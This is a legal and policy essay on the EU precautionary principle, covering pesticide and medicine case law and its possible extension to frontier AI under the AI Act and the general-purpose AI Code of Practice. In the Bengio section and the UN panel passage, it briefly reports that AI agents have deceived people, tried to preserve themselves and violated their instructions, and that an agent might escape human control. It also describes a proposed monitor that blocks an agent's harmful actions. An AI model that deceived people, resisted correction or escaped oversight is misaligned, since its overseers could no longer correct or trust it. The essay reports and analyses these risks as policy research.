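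Pesticide law contains a similar duty. In *Sweden v Commission* (2007), the Court of First Instance annulled the approval of paraquat, a weedkiller. The Commission had failed to deal with studies on a possible link to Parkinson's disease, and one worker's exposure in a field study had exceeded the permitted level. In *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, Leonelli (2021) argues that the EU courts followed a "quantitative threshold" approach in the paraquat and scrapie cases, and defends it as legally tenable and appropriate. The description fits the exposure finding well, since comparing a measurement with a legal limit is easier for a court than deciding how much danger a society should tolerate.

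In *Blaise* (2019), the Court of Justice held that the precautionary principle also binds EU lawmakers when they regulate pesticides. The case began when campaigners in France damaged containers of glyphosate weedkiller in shops. At their criminal trial, they argued that the EU's pesticide regulation was too lax because the companies that apply for approval supply the safety tests. The Court said lawmakers must create a system that gives authorities enough information to assess the health risks before they approve a product.

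But the judges reviewed the regulation only for manifest error and upheld it. They thought it reasonable to make the applicant prove its product was safe, provided that the authorities check the tests and consider other evidence. They also held that an authority cannot approve a pesticide on a summary examination that leaves its long-term toxicity unresolved. The lawmakers therefore had to build a sound procedure, but this duty did not entitle the campaigners to a particular result.

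In *Waddenzee* and the paraquat case, the courts could enforce the precautionary duty because legislation already made approval conditional on safety. In *Artegodan* (2002), the Court of First Instance described the precautionary principle more broadly, as requiring authorities to prevent specific potential risks. That broader requirement is harder to enforce where no legislation specifies what an authority must refuse.

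A duty is also hard to enforce in practice, because a citizen who wants a product banned usually cannot go straight to the General Court, while a company whose product is banned usually can. Environmental groups can, however, ask the Commission to review certain decisions and sue if it refuses. Three such cases succeeded in February 2025. The Commission had repeatedly extended the approvals of pesticides, including glyphosate, while their renewal was delayed. The General Court held that extensions are temporary exceptions that the Commission may not grant automatically or systematically, and that it must check whether the applicant contributed to the delay. The rulings did not remove any of the substances from the market, but they make it harder for an authority to leave a safety review unfinished indefinitely.

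### How consistent the courts have been

Scholars disagree about whether the courts have kept to one standard. *Handling Uncertain Risks* (2017) reports that an earlier study by Janssen and Van Asselt had found the case law so inconsistent that the principle risked becoming an empty tool. Ferri (2025) is more optimistic. After reviewing the judgments for common trends, he concludes that the principle could be key to action in the early phases of an emergency, when people believe there is a serious risk but lack full scientific certainty.

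The RECIPES project's *Taking stock as a basis for the effect of the precautionary principle* (2020), a 192-page EU-funded report edited by Vos and De Smedt, is probably the broadest survey. It covers material published from 2000 to October 2019 and examines international law and five countries (Denmark, Italy, Bulgaria, the Netherlands and Norway) as well as the EU institutions. The researchers chose countries in different parts of Europe to include different legal and regulatory cultures. This range matters because national authorities and courts apply much of EU law.

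Garnett and Parsons studied fewer cases but compared them more directly. They found 109 EU judgments that contained the phrase "precautionary principle", narrowed these to 35 disputes between member states and the EU, and picked four. They added eight pieces of legislation and three regulatory decisions, then rated how strongly each applied the principle. Three pieces of legislation applied it strongly, three moderately and two weakly. But five of the seven judgments and regulatory decisions applied it weakly, meaning the decision-makers demanded firm evidence before accepting a restriction. Of these seven, only the BSE judgment was near the strong end.

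Garnett and Parsons infer that decision-makers ask for less evidence when the threat to human health is severe. This is plausible and would matter a great deal to arguments based on the size of a possible catastrophe, but their four court cases cannot establish it. In the BSE case, where the harm was severe, an EU institution had acted and won. In the other three, where Garnett and Parsons rated the harm as low, a member state wanted the stricter rule and lost. The judges may have been responding to the severity of the harm, the stricter standard for national trade restrictions, or both.

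The selection also left out disputes between companies and EU institutions, including the Pfizer case, in which an EU institution won on incomplete evidence when the feared harm was grave but nobody had yet suffered it. This omission is a more serious limitation than the study's funding. The pesticide producer Syngenta funded the study while its own case against the neonicotinoid restrictions was pending, but Cranfield University's *An empirical study of the use of the precautionary principle* states that Syngenta insisted on complete academic freedom for the researchers, and the paper passed peer review.

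## Who invokes the principle for advanced AI and what they conclude

The case law on the precautionary principle grew out of disputes over beef, feed additives, maize and insecticides. The people who want to apply the principle to advanced AI include law professors, computer scientists, a competition lawyer, official advisers and campaigners. They fear different harms and want different things, and only some of them name the principle. Unlike someone who just urges caution, a speaker who invokes the principle in Europe also has to accept its case law, including the rule against acting on hypothetical risks.

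### From a possible extinction to a legal duty

Druzin and colleagues name the principle and make the most ambitious claim for it, a duty that would bind every state. Their lead author also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, so he is an advocate as well as a scholar. The argument has five steps:

1. Scientists disagree about whether advanced AI threatens humanity, but they generally accept that the risk is not zero, and the harm would be irreversible.
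2. Precaution is a general principle of international law that reaches beyond the environment.
3. The alarm of many leading experts meets the principle's threshold, a threat of serious or irreversible damage.
4. The principle obliges states to act and does not merely permit it.
5. Human rights law also obliges states to protect life.

They conclude that states must regulate the development of AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

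Precaution's status as general law is doubtful, and much of the evidence against it is in the paper's own footnotes. The WTO's Appellate Body said in 1998 that the principle still awaited "authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law. In 2006 a WTO panel added that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea noted only a "trend" in that direction. More recently, in 2024, the same tribunal told states that they must apply the precautionary approach to greenhouse gases that pollute the sea, but that ruling also concerns environmental law.

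Druzin and colleagues argue for extending the principle beyond the environment by pointing out that the Rio Declaration puts human beings at the centre of its concerns. This explains why states protect the environment, but it does not make every danger to people an environmental matter. If it did, the principle would also cover road accidents. Their better evidence is that states have written precaution into agreements on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety, though in each case the rule applies because states agreed to it.

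The paper's comparison with climate change supports the same conclusion. In 1991, when the science was less settled, Vanuatu's ambassador told climate negotiators that small island states could not wait for conclusive proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The islands asked for a treaty instead of relying on a duty that states already had. The treaty adopted a year later included precaution.

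The step from a non-zero risk to a duty is weaker still, because the rulings that Druzin and colleagues cite require more than a non-zero risk. The seabed chamber required "plausible indications of potential risks". In a 2016 case on electronic cigarettes, the Court of Justice referred to "serious scientific information" about a relatively new product. Druzin and colleagues also say that people generally agree the risk is above zero, yet they place AI among the threats whose very existence scientists dispute. Both can be true only if "non-zero" means that nobody can rule the threat out, which is a much weaker claim than it sounds. The argument therefore depends on the experts' alarm, and a court would want to know the basis for it.

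Even a successful argument might produce a smaller duty than its proponents want. The argument relies on *Tătar v Romania* (2009), in which the European Court of Human Rights cited the precautionary principle when it found that Romania had violated the right to private and family life. That case followed a cyanide spill at a gold-processing plant, so there was already evidence of the danger. The court faulted Romania for not seriously assessing the risks or informing the public. By analogy, a government might have to evaluate AI models and publish what it finds. Another case cited in the argument, over a British nuclear fuel plant, suggests a duty to cooperate. In 2001, the Law of the Sea tribunal said that "prudence and caution" required Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the risks.

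Druzin and colleagues go much further and suggest keeping AI products off the market until developers fully understand their possible harms, including any threat to human existence. They concede that a general reversal of the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support. The International Court of Justice declined to infer such a reversal from precaution in its 2010 judgment on a dispute over pulp mills. Requiring full understanding also comes close to the zero-risk standard that the Court of First Instance rejected in Pfizer.

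Their fallback position, that precaution gives states a justification for restricting AI but doesn't oblige them to, is easier to defend. The WTO's Appellate Body has accepted that a government may act in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources. A state that restricted a model could cite this in a trade dispute even if most scientists thought the model safe. It would still have to comply with its trade agreements, because the Appellate Body also held that the precautionary principle does not override the ordinary meaning of those agreements.

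### A safer design in place of agents

Some scientists use the principle to argue for a different kind of AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues invoke it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), where they object to the industry's focus on agents, systems that plan and act by themselves in pursuit of a goal. Current training methods may give an agent goals that its developers never intended, and in some experiments agents have deceived people or tried to preserve themselves. A far more capable agent that behaved this way might permanently escape human control. Bengio and colleagues argue that this possibility is serious enough to justify looking for a safer approach that is still useful.

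They propose "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty. Researchers could use the system to speed up science, including research on AI safety. They could also use it to screen an agent's actions. Before each action, it would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if that probability was too high.

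The proposal to build AI systems without goals of their own answers the common complaint that precaution only ever means stopping. If such a system could provide most of the benefits, giving up agents would sacrifice much less, but it is not clear that it could. Customers buy agents to get work done, and a system that only answers questions leaves the work to somebody else. Anyone could also turn such a system into an agent by connecting it to a program that carries out its answers, so a safe design would still need rules about its use.

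The guard also relies on estimates of the probability of harm, which precaution was supposed to make unnecessary. Someone has to decide how much risk is too much before the guard can block anything, and the Commission's guidance would treat that as a political decision.

The mild version of the principle is enough to support Bengio and colleagues' request that researchers, developers and policymakers favour a safer line of research. Incomplete evidence is a poor reason to refuse that request. A legal ban on agents would need much more justification, including a reason why testing or limits on use would not be sufficient.

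Bengio has also argued for caution as co-chair of a UN panel of 40 experts. When the panel published its first report in July 2026, he said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments not to wait. Neither man named the precautionary principle in the remarks dpa-AFX reported.

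The panel reported a lack of reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems and growing evidence that agents violate their instructions. These specific findings are more useful to an advocate in Europe than the lack of a guarantee, which is a weak argument by itself because scientists cannot guarantee any technology. Evaluators can check claims like these, and a court can then ask whether they did so carefully.

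### Acting before a market tips

Lianos (2025), in *Synthetic futures and competition law*, names the principle but worries about a different harm, that a few companies will gain control over AI and the many markets that depend on it. Critics have accused competition authorities of acting on digital platforms only after a market had tipped, meaning one company was so far ahead that rivals could no longer catch up. Lianos wants authorities to act earlier on AI.

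He criticises what he calls ordinary risk management, the cost-benefit approach that competition economists normally use. An authority lists the possible outcomes $x_i$ of a decision, gives each one a probability $p_i$ and a value $u(x_i)$, and adds up the results:

$$E[u] = \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$$

In an invented example, an AI developer and a chip maker propose to merge. The merger would bring a gain worth 10, but with a small probability it would also create a permanent monopoly, causing a loss of 2,000. If the probability is 1%, the expected result is a loss of 10. If it is 0.1%, the expected result is a gain of 8. The authority's decision therefore depends on a probability it has no good way to measure.

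Lianos has other objections to the method. The probabilities are often just personal beliefs. Analysts tend to concentrate on typical outcomes, and so underestimate rare but enormous losses. They also model markets as returning to balance after a shock, whereas a system with many feedback loops can change suddenly and stay changed. These objections apply at least as well to a loss of control over AI as to a monopoly.

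Under Lianos's approach, authorities would give more weight to evidence of serious and irreversible harm than to evidence of small harms or benefits. Researchers usually assume that no link exists between a practice and a harm until there is strong evidence of one. Lianos would let authorities drop that assumption sooner, so they would raise more false alarms but miss fewer real dangers. Authorities could also adopt presumptions triggered by particular warning signs, and introduce remedies step by step so that they learn from each one.

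Research on pricing algorithms illustrates what early evidence can look like. The worry was that companies' pricing software would learn to keep prices high without any agreement between the people who run it. In 2015 the economist Bruno Salcedo showed that this would happen in theory if the algorithms respond to the market, stay fixed for a while but can be revised later, and can be decoded by rivals. Emilio Calvano and others then had learning algorithms compete in a simulated market, where they learned to charge more than the competitive price. Neither result proves that consumers are paying too much, but a specific mechanism backed by an experiment is a much better reason for precaution than a risk that nobody can rule out.

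Lianos also says that precaution describes how competition authorities already treat new technology better than the cost-benefit model does. This may be true, but an authority's existing practice does not give it new legal powers. He adds that the Court of Justice has pointed to the need for precaution in digital markets, though authorities ignored the suggestion.

A bigger difficulty in using his argument for AI safety is that caution about market power can conflict with caution about loss of control. The usual remedy for a monopoly is more competition, but many safety advocates think competition makes AI developers careless. If they are right, a measure meant to limit market power could make loss of control more likely.

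### Precaution without the name

On 16 November 2026 the European Commission's Chief Scientific Advisors and its ethics group issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. The Commission described a joint statement from the two groups as unusual, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). The advisers' reasoning in the abstract is close to the precautionary principle, though they do not name it there.

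They want the pace of development and deployment to depend on the danger. Low-risk applications could move faster, while deployments that are "high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult-to-reverse" would need stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards. Any one of these conditions is enough, so a system that would be hard to withdraw would need more safeguards even if nobody had shown that it was high-risk. This makes sense when little is known, because people can learn from a mistake they can reverse.

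The advisers also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that develop them. This would help with the scientific evaluation that the Commission's guidance requires. If it couldn't test models itself, the EU would have to rely on the developers' claims or act on very little evidence.

In the abstract, the advisers call safety and security "absolute prerequisites" for development and deployment, but they also ask for a proportionate, risk-based approach. These are hard to reconcile if taken literally, because an absolute prerequisite cannot be weighed against other goals. The advisers probably mean that companies should not give up safety for speed, which is compatible with accepting some risk.

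Human oversight may also be weaker than it sounds. DG Humana, which takes no position on legislation, describes a hypothetical housing clerk who supervises a tool that ranks applicants. She can change any placement but has forty minutes to review two hundred names, or twelve seconds each, so she is unlikely to catch many mistakes. If oversight is the reason for allowing a risky system, someone needs to check that the overseer can do the job.

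Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had taken a different line on pace two months earlier, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced models. Regnier said companies had to prove that their services were safe for Europeans, the Cypriot newspaper Politis reported in *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση*. But he left them to decide whether to stop developing unsafe models, and said the EU supported innovation that complied with its rules. So he took a precautionary position on the burden of proof but not on speed. Asking companies to prove safety goes further than the guidance of 2000, under which they are mostly asked for evidence, though a remark at a press briefing does not change the law.

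In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The laboratories did not pause. In a passage that Druzin and colleagues quote, the signatories complained of a race to build systems that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control".

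The letter does not mention the precautionary principle. Still, the signatories wanted safety protocols that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which amounts to the aggressive version of the principle. This is also close to the standard in *Waddenzee*, but that standard came from legislation, and no comparable law existed for AI models. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of the same year is much less demanding. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and proposes no measures.

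Some of the current debate in Europe is about liability rules, which, unlike precaution, make a company pay for harm after it has happened. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) spoke to Risto Uuk, the Future of Life Institute's head of European policy, and then to Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left when the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. The prospect of paying may make companies more careful, so liability rules can be useful against cyberattacks, but they are much less useful against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or leave nobody to sue.

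French campaigners who want to invoke the principle by name can cite an unusually strong text. Article 5 of the Charter for the Environment, which has had constitutional force since 2005, requires public authorities to assess the risk and adopt provisional, proportionate measures when environmental damage is scientifically uncertain but could be serious and irreversible. Because this is a duty, campaigners would not have to argue that the principle does more than permit action. But the article is limited to environmental damage, so it might cover an engineered pathogen that could spread through wildlife but would not cover an attack on the banking system.

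### What the name offers and what it costs

Invoking the precautionary principle by name appeals to advocates in Brussels mainly because officials already accept it. Advocates don't have to persuade them that governments may act on incomplete science. An official who replies that nobody has proved the danger is giving a bad answer by the EU's own standards.

Advocates who invoke the principle by name also avoid having to state a probability. Experts disagree enormously about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and an advocate who picks a number will have to defend it. The Commission's guidance does not require a number, so advocates can instead discuss how bad the harm would be and how it might happen.

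An advocate who starts without estimating how likely a harm is may need at least a rough estimate later. After the fipronil judgment, the Commission must compare benefits and costs, and it is hard to say how much a society should give up to avoid a harm without some idea of its likelihood.

Many people in the technology industry also dislike the history attached to the name. Opponents already use it as a criticism, as in a 2019 paper by Castro and McLaughlin, cited by Druzin and colleagues, on ten ways the principle undermines progress in AI. Genetically modified maize is a particularly awkward precedent for advocates of AI regulation, because the Court of Justice refused in *Fidenato* to let precaution lower the threshold for an emergency ban. The neonicotinoid restrictions would be a better precedent to cite because they survived in court.

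A restriction on frontier AI could also revive the suspicions of protectionism raised in the GMO and hormone disputes. American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to the UN panel's report as summarised by dpa-AFX, so a European restriction would fall mostly on foreign companies even if it applied equally to all. The advisers' statement may not help, because they call for stronger safeguards and greater European "technological sovereignty" in the same abstract. There are good reasons to want both, but a restriction would be easier to defend abroad if the case for it rested on independent safety tests and not on industrial policy.

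## Whether EU law extends the principle to AI

Article 191 TFEU covers only environmental policy, so advocates who apply the precautionary principle to frontier AI need a legal basis for extending it. The case law and several other treaty articles provide part of that basis. The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 (the AI Act), provides less support than advocates might hope, because its definitions support conflicting conclusions.

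### The slimming-pill judgment

The court ruling that advocates need is about slimming pills. Several member states had long allowed amphetamine-like appetite suppressants, a class of drugs that researchers had linked to an often fatal lung condition. In 1996 the EU's medicines committee recommended keeping them on sale with revised product information. It changed its mind in 1999, though it saw the same dangers, because doctors now agreed that an obesity drug should produce lasting weight loss and no controlled study had shown that these drugs did. In March 2000 the Commission ordered member states to withdraw the authorisations, and the manufacturers sued.

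In *Artegodan GmbH and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2002), the Court of First Instance annulled the Commission's decisions because the Commission had no power to take them. The national authorisations concerned fell outside the procedure it had used. The court added that the decisions would have been unlawful even if the Commission had had that power, and it discussed precaution in this additional part of the judgment.

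The judges accepted that the principle appears in the Treaty only in connection with the environment, but held that it is "broader in scope". Protecting human health is one of the aims of environmental policy. The Treaty also required a high level of protection for health, consumers and the environment, and required the institutions to build health and environmental protection into all their policies. The judges reasoned that because these responsibilities apply to everything the institutions do, the principle must as well. They called it a general principle of Community law, under which authorities must act against "specific potential risks to public health, safety and the environment" and put those interests before economic ones.

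The General Court later repeated this definition in the Bayer case on neonicotinoids. Ferri also describes precaution as a general principle of EU law, although he considers parts of its structure unclear. The original passage carries less weight, though, because the judges did not need it to decide the case. When the Commission appealed, the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2003 solely on the ground that the Commission had lacked the power to act.

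The Commission lost the public-health case in which the Court of First Instance declared precaution a general principle. The court led its press release with the point that the Community cannot exceed the powers conferred on it. In the Bayer case, the General Court included the same limit in its definition of the principle, saying that authorities follow it when they exercise powers that other rules give them. So the Commission could not order a company to withdraw an AI model by citing the precautionary principle. It would need a power under the AI Act or another law, and could then use the principle to decide how to exercise that power.

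The slimming-pill judgment also gives advocates less support on the burden of proof than they sometimes assume. A company must prove that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, but that duty comes from medicines legislation. Once the medicine is on sale, the authority must justify withdrawing it with solid evidence that raises reasonable doubts, the standard from the Bayer case. The judges denied that this standard reverses the burden of proof, and they held that a new medical consensus cannot justify a withdrawal unless it is based on new data. If the same rule applied to AI, a regulator could not restrict a model already on the market just because experts had become more worried about it.

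### Other treaty articles and product law

The treaty provisions that the judgment relied on remain in force under new numbers. Article 11 TFEU requires the Union to integrate environmental protection into its other policies, and Article 168 requires a high level of health protection in all Union policies. Article 169 commits the Union to protecting the health, safety and economic interests of consumers. Under Article 114(3), the Commission must start from a high level of protection when it proposes internal-market laws concerning health, safety, the environment or consumers, and must consider new developments based on scientific facts.

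Article 114 is the most relevant to frontier AI because it is one of the AI Act's two legal bases. The other, Article 16, concerns personal data, and lawmakers relied on it only for a few specific rules, such as those on police use of remote biometric identification. The rules for general-purpose models rest on Article 114, so the duty to aim for a high level of protection applies to them wherever health or safety is at stake. Opponents of extending the principle can still point out that neither article mentions precaution.

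A legislature could provide a high level of protection without adopting the precautionary principle, by setting very strict limits on proven dangers but still requiring proof before it acted. The Court of First Instance derived the principle from several clauses on a high level of protection, read together. Someone who rejects that derivation will not find the principle in Article 114 alone.

A law based on the EU's internal-market powers can still apply the precautionary principle. Lawmakers used those powers to pass REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, and stated in it that the principle underpins its provisions. They used them again for the General Product Safety Regulation of 2023, which authorities must apply with due account of the principle. The 2023 regulation also covers some AI. A recital of the AI Act describes it as a safety net for AI systems in products that do not count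 as high-risk, which would include many household gadgets that run on a language model. It is of little use for regulating the model itself, because a company that rents out a model to other businesses over the internet is not selling a consumer product.

Lawyers on the other side can also cite these laws to argue that EU legislators name the principle when they want it to apply. This is a fair point about legislators' intent, but it does not settle the legal question, because a general principle applies whether or not a law names it.

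### Harms inside and outside the definition

The larger objection is that the precautionary principle, which developed around poisons and infections, may not fit harms to fundamental rights. In the slimming-pill case, the judges spoke of health, safety and the environment. Article 1 of the AI Act also protects fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law.

One way to test this is to go through a list of the feared harms. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the AI Act, went through three drafts. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) would have required companies to treat five risks as systemic. The last column of the table applies the court's wording to each.

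| Risk | What it threatens | Within the court's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks | Life and health | Yes |
| Loss of human oversight | Public safety | Yes, if people could come to physical harm |
| Large-scale cyberattacks | Critical systems | Yes for a hospital or a water supply, doubtful for a payment system |
| Large-scale manipulation | Fundamental rights and democratic values | Probably not |
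| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Equal treatment | Probably not |

The risks that fit the principle are mostly those that advocates of precaution for frontier AI emphasise. The objection therefore refutes the claim that the principle governs the whole AI Act, but it is much weaker against an argument about engineered pathogens or loss of control.

There is a good reason to treat the last two rows differently. Further research can reduce scientific uncertainty and show how often a hiring tool rejects women, but whether the result is unlawful discrimination is a legal question. When a measure interferes with a fundamental right, courts already use another method, asking whether the interference is justified and proportionate.

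Even the first row is open to some doubt. Virginiamycin and the slimming pills could harm people in ordinary use, whereas a model contributes to a biological attack only if somebody decides to carry one out. Governments may call that a security problem, and the treaties leave national security to the member states. The likely reply is that the AI Act regulates the companies that put models on the market, not the attackers. EU law also makes manufacturers consider foreseeable misuse of ordinary products. Still, nothing in the slimming-pill judgment suggests that the court had deliberate attacks in mind when it wrote "safety".

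### Precaution in the AI Act's definitions

Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, as ordinary risk management does. Under a strict reading, nobody can say how large a risk is if its probability can't be estimated, which is a situation the precautionary principle is supposed to help with. A looser reading would accept a rough or qualitative estimate, as the Commission's 2000 guidance does.

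The rules for the most capable general-purpose models work differently. Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if

$$C > 10^{25},$$

where $C$ is the total number of floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, that went into training it. A model with such capabilities counts under Article 51(1) as a model "with systemic risk". Article 55 then requires its provider to test it, assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

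These duties begin without anyone having to show that a particular model is dangerous or estimate how likely it is to cause harm. The company can contest the classification, but under Article 52 it has to argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. These rules are precautionary in substance because incomplete evidence does not delay the duties, and the company, which knows the model best, must produce the missing evidence.

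The compute threshold is also crude. Training compute measures the amount of calculation used to train a model, which is related to what the model can do but is a poor guide to whether it will hurt anyone. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the category moves with the frontier whether or not the frontier is dangerous. Even if every leading model were harmless, some would still be classified as models "with systemic risk". Defenders of the threshold can reply that the classification mostly triggers a duty to investigate, and that regulators need some simple way to decide whom to ask.

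Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk, is harder to classify as precautionary or preventive. It covers a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm need not have happened yet, but under the German distinction between danger prevention and precaution, "reasonably foreseeable" is a test for prevention. Read together with "possible" in Article 55, the definition could also cover a harm whose mechanism is known but whose probability nobody can estimate.

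The precautionary principle could matter in practice where the wording allows two readings, because an official or judge can prefer the one that fits better with a general principle of EU law. After *Fidenato*, the case about genetically modified maize in Italy, an official could use the principle to decide what "reasonably foreseeable" means, but not to drop the requirement.

None of these provisions names the precautionary principle, and the AI Act does not appear to name it anywhere else. The second draft of the code cites provisions of the AI Act on risk management and the meaning of risk, but it cites Article 191 TFEU on precaution. The drafters would presumably have cited the AI Act on precaution too if it had contained a suitable provision.

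### Parliament in 2017 and the expert group in 2019

Official bodies had connected precaution with AI well before the AI Act. In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the Commission to propose civil-law rules on robotics. In an annex, Parliament suggested a voluntary code of conduct under which robotics engineers would follow the precautionary principle by anticipating the effects of their work on safety and taking proportionate precautions, while still encouraging progress. The resolution did not bind the Commission.

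In its policy recommendations of June 2019, the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI favoured rules that vary with the risk, with a precautionary approach for applications whose risks are unacceptable or whose potential harm is substantial. The group counted threats to the democratic process among the serious dangers, so its version of the principle was wider than the one in the slimming-pill judgment.

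Like this advice, the AI Act bans a few practices and imposes lighter duties as the risk falls, but it omits the experts' explicit reference to precaution. Opponents may read this as a rejection, though legislators also leave out things that are hard to agree on or seem unnecessary. The two earlier documents have no legal force, but they are evidence that applying the principle to AI was a familiar idea in Brussels.

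### Recital (g) of the Code of Practice

The clearest official reference to the principle is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which appeared in its final form on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the code, and its safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies whose models fall under the systemic-risk rules. In recital (g) of that chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, signatories recognise "the important role of the Precautionary Principle", particularly for systemic risks that cannot yet be fully assessed because scientific data are missing or poor.

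That is close to the test in the Commission's guidance of 2000. The recital's only practical consequence is that companies should consider where current trends in adoption, research and development are heading when they identify systemic risks. It contains no instruction to stop training or withhold a model. A company that has identified a risk must then analyse it, decide whether it is acceptable and, if it is not, reduce it.

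The drafters added the reference to precaution partway through their work. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) did not name the principle in its recitals, but it already set out a plan for stricter measures against "uncertain risks of severe harm". It suggested that companies might have to reduce a severe risk or "robustly demonstrate an extremely rare likelihood" that it would occur, which would have put a heavy burden of proof on developers.

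The second draft, from December 2024, kept that suggestion and added a recital on the precautionary principle. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025), the drafters removed the suggestion from their plan, along with the detailed performance indicators it belonged to. They still wanted stricter measures against uncertain risks of severe harm. The third draft's general preamble does not mention precaution, but neither did the second draft's, because the recital was among those on systemic risk. In the third draft, the safety and security rules were in a separate document (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025).

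Two changes to the recital between the second draft and the final text could matter. Signatories no longer say that they "will take" the trends into account, but recognise that the trends "should be taken into account". The final text also drops the reference to Article 191, which may be an improvement, since the slimming-pill judgment would be a better authority.

Recital (a) of the code still contains a stricter idea. Signatories accept that they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. This resembles the demand for proof of zero risk that the court rejected in Pfizer, but it is easier to defend in the code because a company that cannot supply the proof only has to use a better method.

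Recital (g) carries less legal weight than a recital in EU legislation because it is part of a voluntary code. Recitals in legislation have no binding force of their own, and courts use them to interpret the articles that follow, but not to contradict them. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the chairs and vice-chairs describe the chapter as one way of complying with some of the AI Act's duties. Signatories "commit" to the measures but only "recognise" what is in the recitals. Keeping every commitment does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the law.

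Recital (g) could still affect how the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, reads the commitments. If a company's successive models had become steadily better at finding software vulnerabilities, and the company ignored this when it listed the next model's risks, the AI Office could cite the recital to argue that the company had not identified those risks properly. It could also cite the requirement that signatories estimate when they expect a model to exceed the highest risk level any of their models has reached. The estimate may be a range or a probability distribution, and signatories must explain its uncertainties.

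The recital is much less relevant to companies that did not sign. They have to demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A September 2026 copy of the Commission's list of signatories names 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not on the list. Most of the leading American developers have thus acknowledged the principle in writing, though some of the smaller signatories may never build a model that the chapter covers.

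The AI Office had already noted in the second draft that "systemic risk" must mean the same thing for every provider, whether or not it has signed the code. Signatories therefore cannot change the term's meaning in the AI Act by agreeing to a recital. Recital (g) does offer advocates evidence of official acceptance, because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the code was an adequate way to show compliance. They would hardly have done so if they had thought precaution incompatible with the Act. But this evidence is not entirely independent of the advocates, since Bengio, who chaired one of the groups that wrote the chapter, had already invoked the principle against AI agents in his own research.

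### Rival readings of the AI Act

Scholars disagree about how precautionary the AI Act is, partly because they focus on different parts of it. Teichmann (2026) reads it as precaution balanced by proportionality. The systemic-risk rules fit this description well, since they impose duties without proof of danger but do not require permission to sell a model. The code likewise has one recital on precaution and another on proportionality. But proportionality limits every EU measure, so the description would fit most of the EU's safety legislation. It also does not specify how strict a duty a given level of uncertainty justifies.

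In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Martin Ebers, by contrast, agrees that rules should depend on risk but argues that important parts of the AI Act do not. He thinks officials can still correct much of this when they apply the Act. His paper acknowledges support from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology companies. This support is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it does not refute it.

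Part of the criticism is persuasive. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, so the proposal's impact assessment could not have compared their benefits and costs. The Commission largely lost the fipronil case because it had omitted such a comparison. Courts give lawmakers more discretion than they gave the Commission in that case, but the Commission would be wise to compare the benefits and costs before it tightens the rules.

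Ebers and Teichmann may disagree less about what the AI Act says than about whether to approve of it. A duty that applies to a whole class of models before anyone has measured the risk of each is a defect if regulation should follow measured risk, but it is the intended result if regulation should not wait for those measurements.

A third reading is that constitutional values govern the AI Act more than science does. This explains the bans well. Lawmakers prohibited certain kinds of social scoring because they considered them incompatible with human dignity and equality, a judgment that experiments were unlikely to change. It explains the rules on frontier models less well, because Article 55 mostly requires providers to collect technical evidence through testing and incident reports. Values do affect how much risk people will accept, but the Commission's guidance of 2000 already left politicians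 to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

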